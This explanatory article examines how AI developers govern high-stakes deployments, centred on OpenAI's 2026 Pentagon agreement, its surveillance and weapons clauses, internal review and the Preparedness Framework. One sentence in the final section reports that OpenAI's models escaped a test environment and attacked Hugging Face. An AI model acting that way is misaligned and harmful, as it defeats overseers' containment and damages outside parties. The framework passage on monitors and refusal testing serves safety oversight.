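# How AI companies make high-stakes deployment decisions: internal review, board oversight and time to deliberate

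## What counts as a high-stakes deployment decision

A high-stakes deployment decision is a decision to use an AI system where an error could cause severe, widespread or hard-to-reverse harm. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, face such decisions when they release a new model to the public, or when an army, a police force or a children's service asks to use it. Outsiders can question or criticise the choice, but at most of these companies nobody outside can stop it, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). The outcome therefore depends heavily on who inside the company reviews the proposal, who decides, who can halt it and how long they have. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, the US defence department, and in early March a departing executive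 objected that the company had announced it before defining the guardrails.

Deployment has a fairly settled meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as making an AI system available for its intended use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Deployment can be external, for customers or the public, or internal, for the developer's own staff. Internal use usually comes first. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies run their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible public release. It cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an early version of which was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Legal usage is often broad enough to cover internal deployment.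 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found that in most of the more than 20 passed and proposed US and EU legal texts it reviewed, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

### Releasing a model and supplying it for a use

People use "deployment" both for releasing a model at all and for supplying a model, often one already on sale, to a particular customer for a particular purpose. A company has to decide whether to do each.

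In a model review, the internal assessment behind a release, reviewers ask what the model can do, whether it has dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards suffice. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a deployed system, whether a contract clause, a technical control, monitoring or assigned staff. In a use review, reviewers look at the customer, the contract and the application. They ask who will rely on the output, what happens to people when it is wrong, and whether the company would find out. These questions matter even for a model that can't help anyone build a weapon, because it can still misread a message and lead to an innocent person being put under surveillance.

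EU and California law distinguish between deployments in different ways. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, separates "placing on the market" from "putting into service". The first means making a system or model available in the Union for the first time. The second means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), attaches its main disclosure duty to the model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That clause doesn't require a new report when a company supplies an unchanged model to a new agency, so the company could comply without examining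 the agency. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

When a customer wants its own version of a model, with extra training or fewer refusals, the company faces both decisions at once. The model and the use are both new, so the company needs both reviews.

### One proposal, from memo to monitoring

A hypothetical case shows how a company's options narrow. The company sells a general-purpose model to the public. In early March, a defence ministry asks to run it on a classified network, where analysts would use it to summarise intercepted messages and rank them by how soon a person should read them.

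At this stage, the proposal is a three-page memo from the sales team. The company can still change any part of it, or decline with a phone call and lose only the sale. Its time to deliberate starts here and lasts until it can no longer withdraw without losing much more.

The company spends April on evaluation. The model passed its review a year ago, but nobody tested it then on the dialects that matter to this ministry. Testers now find that in one dialect, the summaries omit the word "not" in 3% of messages. The company can retrain the model, exclude the dialect, or narrow the task from ranking to translation. Each option would take engineers some weeks, and the company can still withdraw if the ministry dislikes the result.

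In May the team designs the safeguards. It proposes a ban on using the output to select a person for a strike. This would be a red line, a use the company says it will not permit under any agreement. The team adds a filter that blocks such requests, a log of every ranking, and two employees with security clearance on site. The filter is mostly engineering work. The log and the two employees need access to the ministry's network, which only the ministry can grant, and the company has the best chance of getting that access while the ministry is still waiting for it to sign.

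In June, colleagues review the test results and safeguards. These reviewers did not write the proposal, and their pay does not depend on the sale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that under risk-management standards, the developer assesses the risk again after adding safeguards and, if it is still unacceptable, adds more or halts the deployment. The reviewers ask for a second round of tests on the weak dialect, which takes three weeks and causes some resentment in the sales team.

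In early July, the executive with authority to decide approves the deployment, on condition that the system handles no messages in the dialect where it performs poorly. She can still reverse her decision by holding another meeting, because the company has made no promise to the ministry.

Signing the contract in mid-July fixes its terms. After that, the company needs the ministry's consent to tighten the red line, add a second log or introduce any other safeguard its lawyers left out. To leave, it must use whatever exit the contract provides, including the notice period and penalties.

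The announcement comes a week later. It doesn't change the code or the contract, but any retreat would now be public, and employees, rivals and other governments have read the company's account of what it agreed to.

The system goes live on 1 October, when the customer first uses it, and from then on its mistakes affect people. Engineers can correct the model within days, but an analyst who read an incorrect summary in the first week may already have acted on it. Withdrawing the system also interrupts work that the ministry has begun to rely on it for.

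Monitoring continues until the contract ends. The company can update, restrict or suspend the system if it can detect problems and has kept the right to act. The AI Act also distinguishes between acting before and after a system reaches users. It uses "withdrawal" for preventing a system in the supply chain from becoming available, and "recall" for taking back or disabling one that users already have.

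In real projects, the steps overlap, and engineers go back to the design after the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run, may already have made it inevitable. A company can keep the option of stopping for longer by using staged access, which means releasing to a limited group of users before, or instead of, a general release. For example, the ministry and the company would have learned a good deal from having twenty analysts work on archived messages for two months, before anyone's liberty depended on a summary.

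### Announcement, signature and go-live

The announcement, signature and go-live of a deployment deal are separate events that commit the company to different people, though the public tends to hear of the deal on the day it is announced. An announcement puts the company's reputation with the public at stake, a signature gives the customer a claim that a court can enforce, and go-live exposes third parties to the system's errors.

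They also don't come in a fixed order. Suppose the minister announces the deal in May, before the safeguards exist. The company has signed nothing, and go-live is still set for 1 October. But a collapse would now embarrass the company, which makes it harder to withdraw and weakens its bargaining position. The ministry knows this and can refuse the on-site employees at little risk.

An early announcement may do little harm if the contract lets the company withhold launch until the system passes specified tests, because the company can still work on safeguards in the months after signing. Engineers might even design better safeguards once they can see the network. To judge the decision, one therefore has to know which safeguards were still undecided on the day of the announcement and whether the company could refuse to switch the system on without them, not just the date.

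### Who may recommend, decide and block

Decision rights are the rules on who may recommend a deployment, decide it, block it or only be informed of it. The consultancy Bain divides the roles in any large decision into five: recommend, give input, agree, decide and perform. The decider commits the organisation to action. The "agree" role is ambiguous, and a company chart could use the word for either of two powers. In Bain's description, someone with this role can delay a recommendation that needs more work. In a summary of the same scheme for Harvard Business Review, a recommendation cannot move forward until that person agrees, which comes close to a veto.

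A five-member safety committee in the invented case would affect the decision differently depending on its authority, even if its members, their expertise and their opinion of the dialect problem stayed the same. If the committee only gives input, it writes a memo about the weak dialect, and the executive may approve the deal the same afternoon. If it can block the deal, approval waits until the members are satisfied or someone with the authority to override them does so. If it makes the decision, its members are responsible for the outcome and feel the pressure of the sales target themselves. If it only has a right to be informed, it may not learn of the deal until the public announcement. Even a veto can be ineffective if the committee first meets in August, after the contract is signed, because blocking the deal would then mean breaking the contract.

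Rosenbacke and colleagues require the power to stop a project, rather than just to recommend a stop or request a delay. Their model is the rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. They add that if nobody has used or tested this power, it is only a claim. The drawback of their model is that the more people who can halt a project, the more often it halts for poor reasons. Bain recommends clear decision rights as a way to make critical decisions promptly as well as properly.

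A company can adopt the Three Lines Model, a widely used corporate scheme for managing risk, without saying who can stop a launch. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the model's three roles: the people who provide the product are ultimately responsible for managing its risk, a second group supports and challenges them, and internal auditors tell the board of directors how well the arrangement works. Neither challenging the first group nor reporting to the board is the same as having a veto.

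Companies' published policies on these decisions are uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and approvals. Within the decision-making score, companies did best on protocols for go/no-go decisions, with ten of the twelve scoring 50% or higher. Only one company explicitly designated risk owners. The scores cover only documents, and a clear written protocol is weak evidence of what a company does in the week before a launch.

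A deployment recommendation may now come from an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies list the go/no-go decisions they reserve for humans, including those about internal deployment, and explain how the people who approve an agent's proposal form their own judgement. Otherwise, a person with the right to decide can end up doing little more than confirming what the agent proposed.

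### What makes a context sensitive

A sensitive context is a setting, such as defence, intelligence, policing or services for minors, where misuse is grave or hard for the company to observe. When a customer reaches a model through the company's own servers, the company can log requests and cut off a user. On a ministry's classified network, the company may see nothing and must then rely on the customer's word that its red lines are respected. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that defence and intelligence systems leave a public record least often and are more likely than others to do irreversible harm. They offer no count to support the claim about harm, though secrecy makes the claim about public records hard to dispute.

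Irreversibility is the next feature. The commentary on the UN's principles for business and human rights, in Shift's *Pillar 2*, defines the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and irremediable character, which roughly mean how grave it is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can put it right. SB 53 sets a much higher threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A wrongful detention is irreversible, because the person can't get the months back, but it falls far below that threshold.

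The people who bear such harm are often third parties. Someone whose message the model misreads has signed no contract, cannot switch suppliers and may never learn that a model was involved. The buyer and seller can both be satisfied with a system that fails this person, so customer satisfaction is a poor safeguard here.

Lastly, a decision may be high-stakes because the customer is more powerful than the supplier. A company that turns down a contract ordinarily loses only the revenue. In March 2026, however, the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, after the company had insisted on contractual limits on the government's use of its models and had spoken publicly about its concerns (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The designation allowed the government to prohibit its contractors from using Anthropic's products.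 Anthropic challenged both declarations, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, under a statute with a broader definition of risk. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a specific contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order. Anthropic has challenged that ruling. Even if it wins, other suppliers have seen that refusing a government can lose them much more than the sale.

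Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the appeals court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. This matters for safeguards because suppliers also use updates to repair faults or tighten filters after deployment. A customer may therefore see the same access that monitoring needs as a threat.

Few customers have nearly this much leverage. A school district that buys a tutoring system cannot blacklist its supplier across an industry, but the system's errors can harm children, and some of that harm may last. One or two of these features are enough to justify a use review.

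### Three questions about the process

A company can have reviewers, a committee and a waiting period and still deploy exactly what it would have deployed without them. Whether they make a difference depends on whether review changes decisions, whether boards can stop a deployment, and whether more time improves the decision. Proposals that came out narrower, later or not at all would be evidence that review changes decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of outright stops. A board safety committee, a group of directors charged with overseeing safety decisions, may have the power under its charter to stop a deployment but lack the information or notice to use it. More time helped in the invented case, where a month of testing found the missing "not". But another three months of meetings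 might have found nothing, and a rival with fewer safeguards might have taken the contract in the meantime.

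## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and the objection that it was announced too early

On Friday 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified military work, about two days after the first reported call on the subject between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Pentagon. Altman announced the agreement that night. By Monday the company was adding limits on surveillance. On Saturday 7 March, Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned, objecting that the company had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined". OpenAI published some of the contract language before and after it added the surveillance limits, so outsiders can check part of her claim.

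### Two days from call to announcement

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to build military prototypes under a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, xAI and Anthropic. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work with 3 million civilian and military users (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI, 2026). On classified networks the Pentagon relied on Anthropic, which was refusing to let it use the models for "all lawful purposes" without explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm that Friday to back down.

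Reports roughly agree on when OpenAI entered the talks, but not on who called whom. According to the New York Times, as relayed by The Decoder, Altman called Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, on 25 February, and they had a rough framework within a day. But Michael told the New Yorker, as quoted by the news site Hvylya, "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump." He also recalled that he "needed to hurry and find alternatives". If he is right, OpenAI was in a good position to ask for terms, because the Pentagon had come to it in need of a supplier.

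On the Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Soon afterwards, Altman told OpenAI's staff at a meeting that a potential agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) cites a source at the meeting and a written summary of it. Altman said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the layers of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use, and would not force the company to override a model that refused a task. He said the government was also willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract. Staff heard that leaders had found foreign surveillance the hardest part of the deal. A few hours later, Altman announced on X that the two sides had reached an agreement.

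*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the contract amendment is dated the same day as the announcement. The Intercept, which published the article, obtained the amendment through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. OpenAI therefore seems to have committed itself to the Pentagon and to the public within hours of each other.

OpenAI may have had more than two days to think about the deal. Biddle found a document that both sides signed on 6 February. It indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of its 2025 contract. But it is unclear how much that version had in common with the classified terms, and Altman was still calling the deal a potential one on the afternoon before he announced it.

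### The contract before and after the weekend

OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, using the administration's name for the defence department. The post listed three uses as red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. It also quoted part of the contract. OpenAI added language to the page on 2 March.

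| Matter | Terms published on 28 February | After the additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' "private information" | Also no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | Also no deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
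| Pentagon intelligence agencies | No exclusion; intelligence work had to follow listed laws and directives | The department affirmed that agencies such as the NSA will not use the services |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change |

The first surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained" monitoring, which left room for monitoring under some constraint, and its term "private information" arguably did not cover data that anyone can buy. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the wording would have left location records, web browsing data and personal financial information from data brokers "up for grabs". Capable AI makes this gap more serious. According to Fortune (2026), experts have long warned that advanced AI can automatically assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a full picture of a person's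 life, and can do this for very large numbers of people.

The added language deals directly with purchased data, but the ban still depends on intent. An analyst might ask the system to find patterns in phone-location data from a foreign city, and the data might include several hundred American travellers. The Pentagon could argue that this use was neither "intentional" nor "deliberate" because nobody set out to monitor them. The ban also opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws". A lawyer for the department might read that as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, while a lawyer for OpenAI would say it only lists the laws behind a separate promise.

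The exclusion of intelligence agencies is looser than it first looks. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said it covers the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). But OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" the exclusion, and it is not in the two clauses the company quoted as new contract language. OpenAI's post says that serving these agencies would take a new agreement, whereas Altman spoke of a "follow-on modification" to the existing one, which sounds like a smaller step. Mulligan's list also omits US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with it at the time. That doesn't contradict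 what OpenAI said about the intelligence agencies, but a reader of the announcement could easily have thought the exclusion was wider.

Nothing changed on autonomous weapons, and the published clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line. OpenAI says it does not permit the use of its technology to direct such weapons, but the contract bars the system from independently directing them only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. Mulligan argued that the contract codifies present law and policy and so protects against later changes. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, disagreed. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that the department can change its own policies "whenever it wants" and that the published language does not oblige it to keep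 the current ones. He thought the contract did seem to hold the department to existing interpretations of surveillance law. The published text gives some support to his view on weapons, because it cites a directive dated 25 January 2023 for the testing of autonomous systems but gives no date for the "Department policy" on human control.

OpenAI puts more weight on where its models run. It supplies them only through the cloud, not on "edge" systems, which can include aircraft and drones, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model at the edge. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had considered the same arrangement and rejected it as inadequate. A model on a server in Virginia can still make a battlefield decision if the connection is good enough. Altman's stated principle of "human responsibility for the use of force" is also looser than the human oversight Anthropic asked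 for. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points out that a government can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired, while oversight has to come before.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and the Pentagon ever signed the new surveillance language. Axios reported on 2 March that they had agreed on it but not formally signed it. Altman's post, reproduced by Townhall (2026), described the change as still to come: "We are going to amend our deal to add this language". In September an OpenAI spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the company's "signed agreement" reflects its three red lines, but his statement did not mention the March wording. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have published a signed amendment.

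### The staff meeting of 3 March and Kalinowski's resignation

The United States and Israel struck Iran less than a day after Altman's announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, so staff were soon asking about an actual war. On Tuesday 3 March, Altman told them that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon uses its technology. An employee might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, or the reverse, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", he said, according to a source quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* similarly describes OpenAI's role beyond its agreed safeguards as advisory. Altman's position is reasonable for a supplier to an elected government,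 but it makes the terms agreed at the start more important, because the company has given up its say over individual operations.

Kalinowski resigned four days later. Reports describe her job differently. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026), which carried Reuters reporting, says she oversaw hardware. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), an NPR report, calls her a member of technical staff focused on robotics and hardware. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) calls her the company's most senior hardware executive and says she joined in November 2024 to lead robotics and consumer hardware. These descriptions are compatible, since a "member of technical staff" can run a division. None of them describes her as working on government contracts or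 taking part in the talks with the Pentagon. She was well placed to know how OpenAI usually makes decisions, but her posts are not an account from inside the negotiation.

She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". In a later post she called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and added that such matters are "too important for deals or announcements to be rushed". She said she was acting on principle and had deep respect for Altman and the team. She resigned even though OpenAI had already published the new surveillance language.

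Her posts are short. Filled out, the argument in them runs roughly as follows:

1. When OpenAI announced the deal, it had not settled the safeguards on surveillance and lethal autonomy.
2. A company that has announced a deal finds it harder to settle them.
3. Matters this serious need more deliberation than OpenAI gave them.
4. The fault therefore lies in how OpenAI made the decision, whatever the merits of the deal.

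She did not make the claim about bargaining power herself. But without something like it, announcing early might be no worse than clumsy publicity.

### How much was settled on the night

OpenAI had more in place on 27 February than Kalinowski's phrase suggests. That afternoon, Altman described to staff the red lines, the cloud-only limit and OpenAI's control of the safety stack. The contract amendment of that date provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of that section before releasing the document to The Intercept.

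The surveillance terms, by contrast, seem to have been unsettled in substance when Altman made his announcement. OpenAI presents the March language as a clarification, written "to make our principles as clear as possible", and says that the department had regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal throughout. But when Mulligan was asked about purchased data that weekend, she said, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", and pointed instead to the general ban on mass surveillance. Two days later, the company had language on such data. The Pentagon could still buy it, but had agreed not to use OpenAI's system to track Americans with it. Bullock, who had criticised the first version, called the second "a significant improvement".

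Some of the technical safeguards were still plans, which Altman said OpenAI "will build". Kahn reports that they were to include classifiers, which check each request and refuse those likely to cross a red line, and perhaps extra training to make the models less likely to comply with such requests. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment and safety at OpenAI, thought that people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since a supplier always depends to some extent on how the department interprets the contract. Mulligan said that usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything". These points support OpenAI's best reply to Kalinowski, which is that if the controls that matter are technical, and OpenAI can build and update them itself, it could safely leave some of the work until after the announcement.

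I would give this reply more weight if outsiders could see the clauses that secure OpenAI's control of those classifiers. Bullock argued more generally that nobody can judge from a small published part of the contract how firm the limits are. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from releasing the rest.

So Kalinowski was right about surveillance, because an important gap remained when OpenAI announced the deal. OpenAI did have a settled clause on lethal autonomy, so her complaint there must be either that the clause was too weak or that the company had not thought about it for long enough. The first is an objection to the deal itself rather than to when it was announced.

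### Bargaining after the announcement

The best available evidence is against the idea that announcing a deal weakens a company's bargaining position. Altman went back to Michael over the weekend, asked to rework the contract and had an agreed text by Monday. If the Pentagon had held all the bargaining power, it would have had no reason to reopen terms it had just secured.

However, a collapse of the deal would have embarrassed the Pentagon as well as OpenAI. The Pentagon had just dropped the supplier it relied on for classified work, and its new deal was drawing the same criticism as the old dispute. Axios reported that an agreement with OpenAI seemed at risk unless someone addressed the worries about mass surveillance. OpenAI had its own reasons to ask for changes, because customers were deleting ChatGPT, with uninstalls reportedly up 295%, and researchers at the company were criticising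 the deal in public.

Publishing the clauses also served as a partial review, because within a day of the post, lawyers, reporters and OpenAI's own employees had read them and found the weak wording. If OpenAI had kept the text confidential until the system went live, the reference to "private information" might still be the only protection against the use of purchased data.

The Pentagon gave up little by accepting the new language, though, if it had no plans to monitor Americans. One of its officials told Axios that the language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The weapons clause would have been harder to change, and there is no report that OpenAI tried. OpenAI also signed and announced the agreement together, so nobody can tell whether the signature or the announcement would have held it back if the Pentagon had refused.

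### The case for moving quickly

Altman conceded the haste within a day, saying in a question-and-answer session on X on the night of 28 February that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". On 2 March he told employees, in a memo that he then made public, "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He wrote that the issues were "super complex" and that the company had been trying to avoid a much worse outcome, but that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He called it a good learning experience for "higher-stakes decisions in the future". He admitted problems with speed and appearance, but didn't say that the terms had been wrong or that the company had left out a step.

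OpenAI had serious reasons for acting when it did. It says it originally stayed out of classified work because it felt its safeguards and systems were not ready, and that it had been working on them since. If so, the two days of talks followed a longer period of preparation. The company has not said who judged the safeguards ready or what tests that judgment was based on.

OpenAI mainly wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the AI companies. According to Kahn, the dispute raised the prospect that Washington would nationalise a laboratory or force one to hand over its technology. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Altman said that if the deal led to de-escalation, "we will look like geniuses", and if not, people would go on calling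 the company "rushed and uncareful".

The result is mixed. The government went ahead with the designation in March, but relations with the rest of the industry held up better. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced new deals for its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). Its statement, reposted on Campfyre, names eight companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI's deal may have helped bring this about, but I wouldn't credit the February announcement with much of it, because the other seven also had a large customer to win and had seen what happened to Anthropic.

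OpenAI announced the agreement before deployment began, so no analyst was going to search American phone records with its models that weekend. This limits the harm that a rushed announcement could do. According to Hvylya, OpenAI lacked the security accreditation for the classified systems that used Anthropic's models. However, a $50 billion deal announced that Friday brought its technology into Amazon's cloud, which the Pentagon relies on. Some time after the signing, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for the classified networks.

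But the case for hurrying is weaker because OpenAI could not have replaced Anthropic's models on Saturday morning, and the Pentagon had given itself six months to phase them out. Another week of talks would have left no military user without a system. OpenAI might have lost the deal, since xAI had also signed a contract for classified work, and Altman warned in the leaked transcript that xAI could tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want". The conflict with Anthropic might also have got worse. OpenAI could reasonably have decided to hurry because of these risks to itself and its industry, but that would have been a choice rather than a necessity.

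The unclassified version of ChatGPT took much longer to reach its users. OpenAI announced it on 9 February. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported an early July launch, but that date slipped. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the system went live on 31 August after months of security testing. That was 203 days after the announcement. But even months of security testing may not include checking whether a surveillance clause covers purchased data.

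OpenAI probably needed little more deliberation to find the gap it later closed, which concerned purchased data. The issue was no secret among the people involved. According to The Atlantic, as Kahn relays, it was one of the main points on which Anthropic's talks had stalled, though OpenAI wrote on 28 February that it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach a deal. A lawyer with no stake in closing the agreement could well have found the same gap the public did, given a weekend with the draft. The weapons clause raises harder questions about what human control means, and I doubt a few more days would have settled them.

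### Who reviewed the deal

Kalinowski's conclusion is about governance, but a quick decision isn't necessarily bad governance. A board can authorise its chief executive to sign contracts, and some contracts must be signed quickly. No one can show that the process was faulty without knowing how OpenAI reviewed the terms.

Very little is public about who at OpenAI reviewed the agreement. Altman himself dealt with Michael. Mulligan and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, spoke at the staff meeting on 27 February. Barak, who works on safety, defended the agreement the next day, but that doesn't show that he or anyone else had reviewed it beforehand. OpenAI promises to keep "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", but that promise applies once the system is in use.

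There appears to be no public record that OpenAI's board, or its Safety and Security Committee, reviewed the agreement before the announcement or before the March changes. OpenAI mentioned neither body in its long post about the agreement. They may have discussed it in private, and one board member, Paul Nakasone, had unusually relevant experience as a former head of both the NSA and Cyber Command. If directors did discuss it, though, OpenAI had good reason to say so, because its chief executive was apologising for haste that week.

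According to Nolan, some employees and independent analysts asked for independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned staff. OpenAI doesn't say in its published account whether it agreed.

OpenAI consulted more widely after signing the contract. On 8 July, more than four months after the deal, it published principles for its work with governments on national security and law enforcement. NeuronFeed reports that David Kris, a national security expert, helped to develop them and that the company held listening sessions with employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. OpenAI says that the principles apply to its existing work with the Pentagon and that the February restrictions are consistent with them.

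This evidence establishes part of Kalinowski's conclusion. OpenAI committed itself before closing a gap that it was able to close three days later, and Altman accepts that it went too fast. That is a fault in the process even if the deal was a good one. OpenAI has not said what review such a contract requires, so we don't know whether anyone bypassed a required review.

### The agreement since the summer

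The Intercept reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon was using tools developed from the 2025 prototypes across its classified networks. Neither side seems to have published the date on which OpenAI's models went live there, so the time between signature and first classified use is unknown. Unclassified use is much broader. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, described the rollout of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil at the start of that month.

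A week later a dispute broke out over what the contract contains. Papers released to The Intercept included a version of OpenAI's contract that contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely refuses military requests. That would be hard to reconcile with Altman's assurance that the government would not force a model to do what it had refused. Evans said that the document was an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the signed agreement does not include it. The Pentagon also denied agreeing to it.

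The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation because the department needed more time to look into it. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a customer may well propose a term that its supplier strikes out. But six months after the announcement, the government's lawyer could not say with confidence which document was the contract.

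By late November OpenAI was still describing its Pentagon work in the same terms. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (26 November 2026) repeats the three red lines and says that the July principles cover the existing work. The company has also hired people who know the Pentagon well. Zier, who leads its national security strategic initiatives, was deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Mint's *Why Sam Altman Needs An Ex-US Army Secretary At OpenAI* reports the appointment of Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, as a senior counsellor. There is no report of a further change to the weapons clause.

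## How a new model is reviewed before release

OpenAI has published the steps for approving a new model, but not those for approving a contract like the Pentagon's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out what staff must test before a release, who advises on the results and who decides. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. A month later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has since announced new rules in separate posts, but it doesn't appear to have published a replacement framework by late November, so the approval steps are still those of 2025.

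### From test results to a launch decision at OpenAI

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach High is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

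OpenAI staff first measure what the model can do without its safeguards. They run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model. Each automated test has an indicative threshold set in advance, but the group also considers how good the tests were. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

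If the model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and assesses the risk that remains. For instance, a novice might get help with a biological attack by wording a request cleverly enough to get past the model's refusals. The company might respond with training that makes the refusals harder to get around and a monitor that catches harmful use that the training doesn't prevent. OpenAI suggests testing the training by measuring how often hired attackers succeed for a given amount of effort, and testing the monitor by measuring how much harmful use it detects and how often it raises a false alarm.

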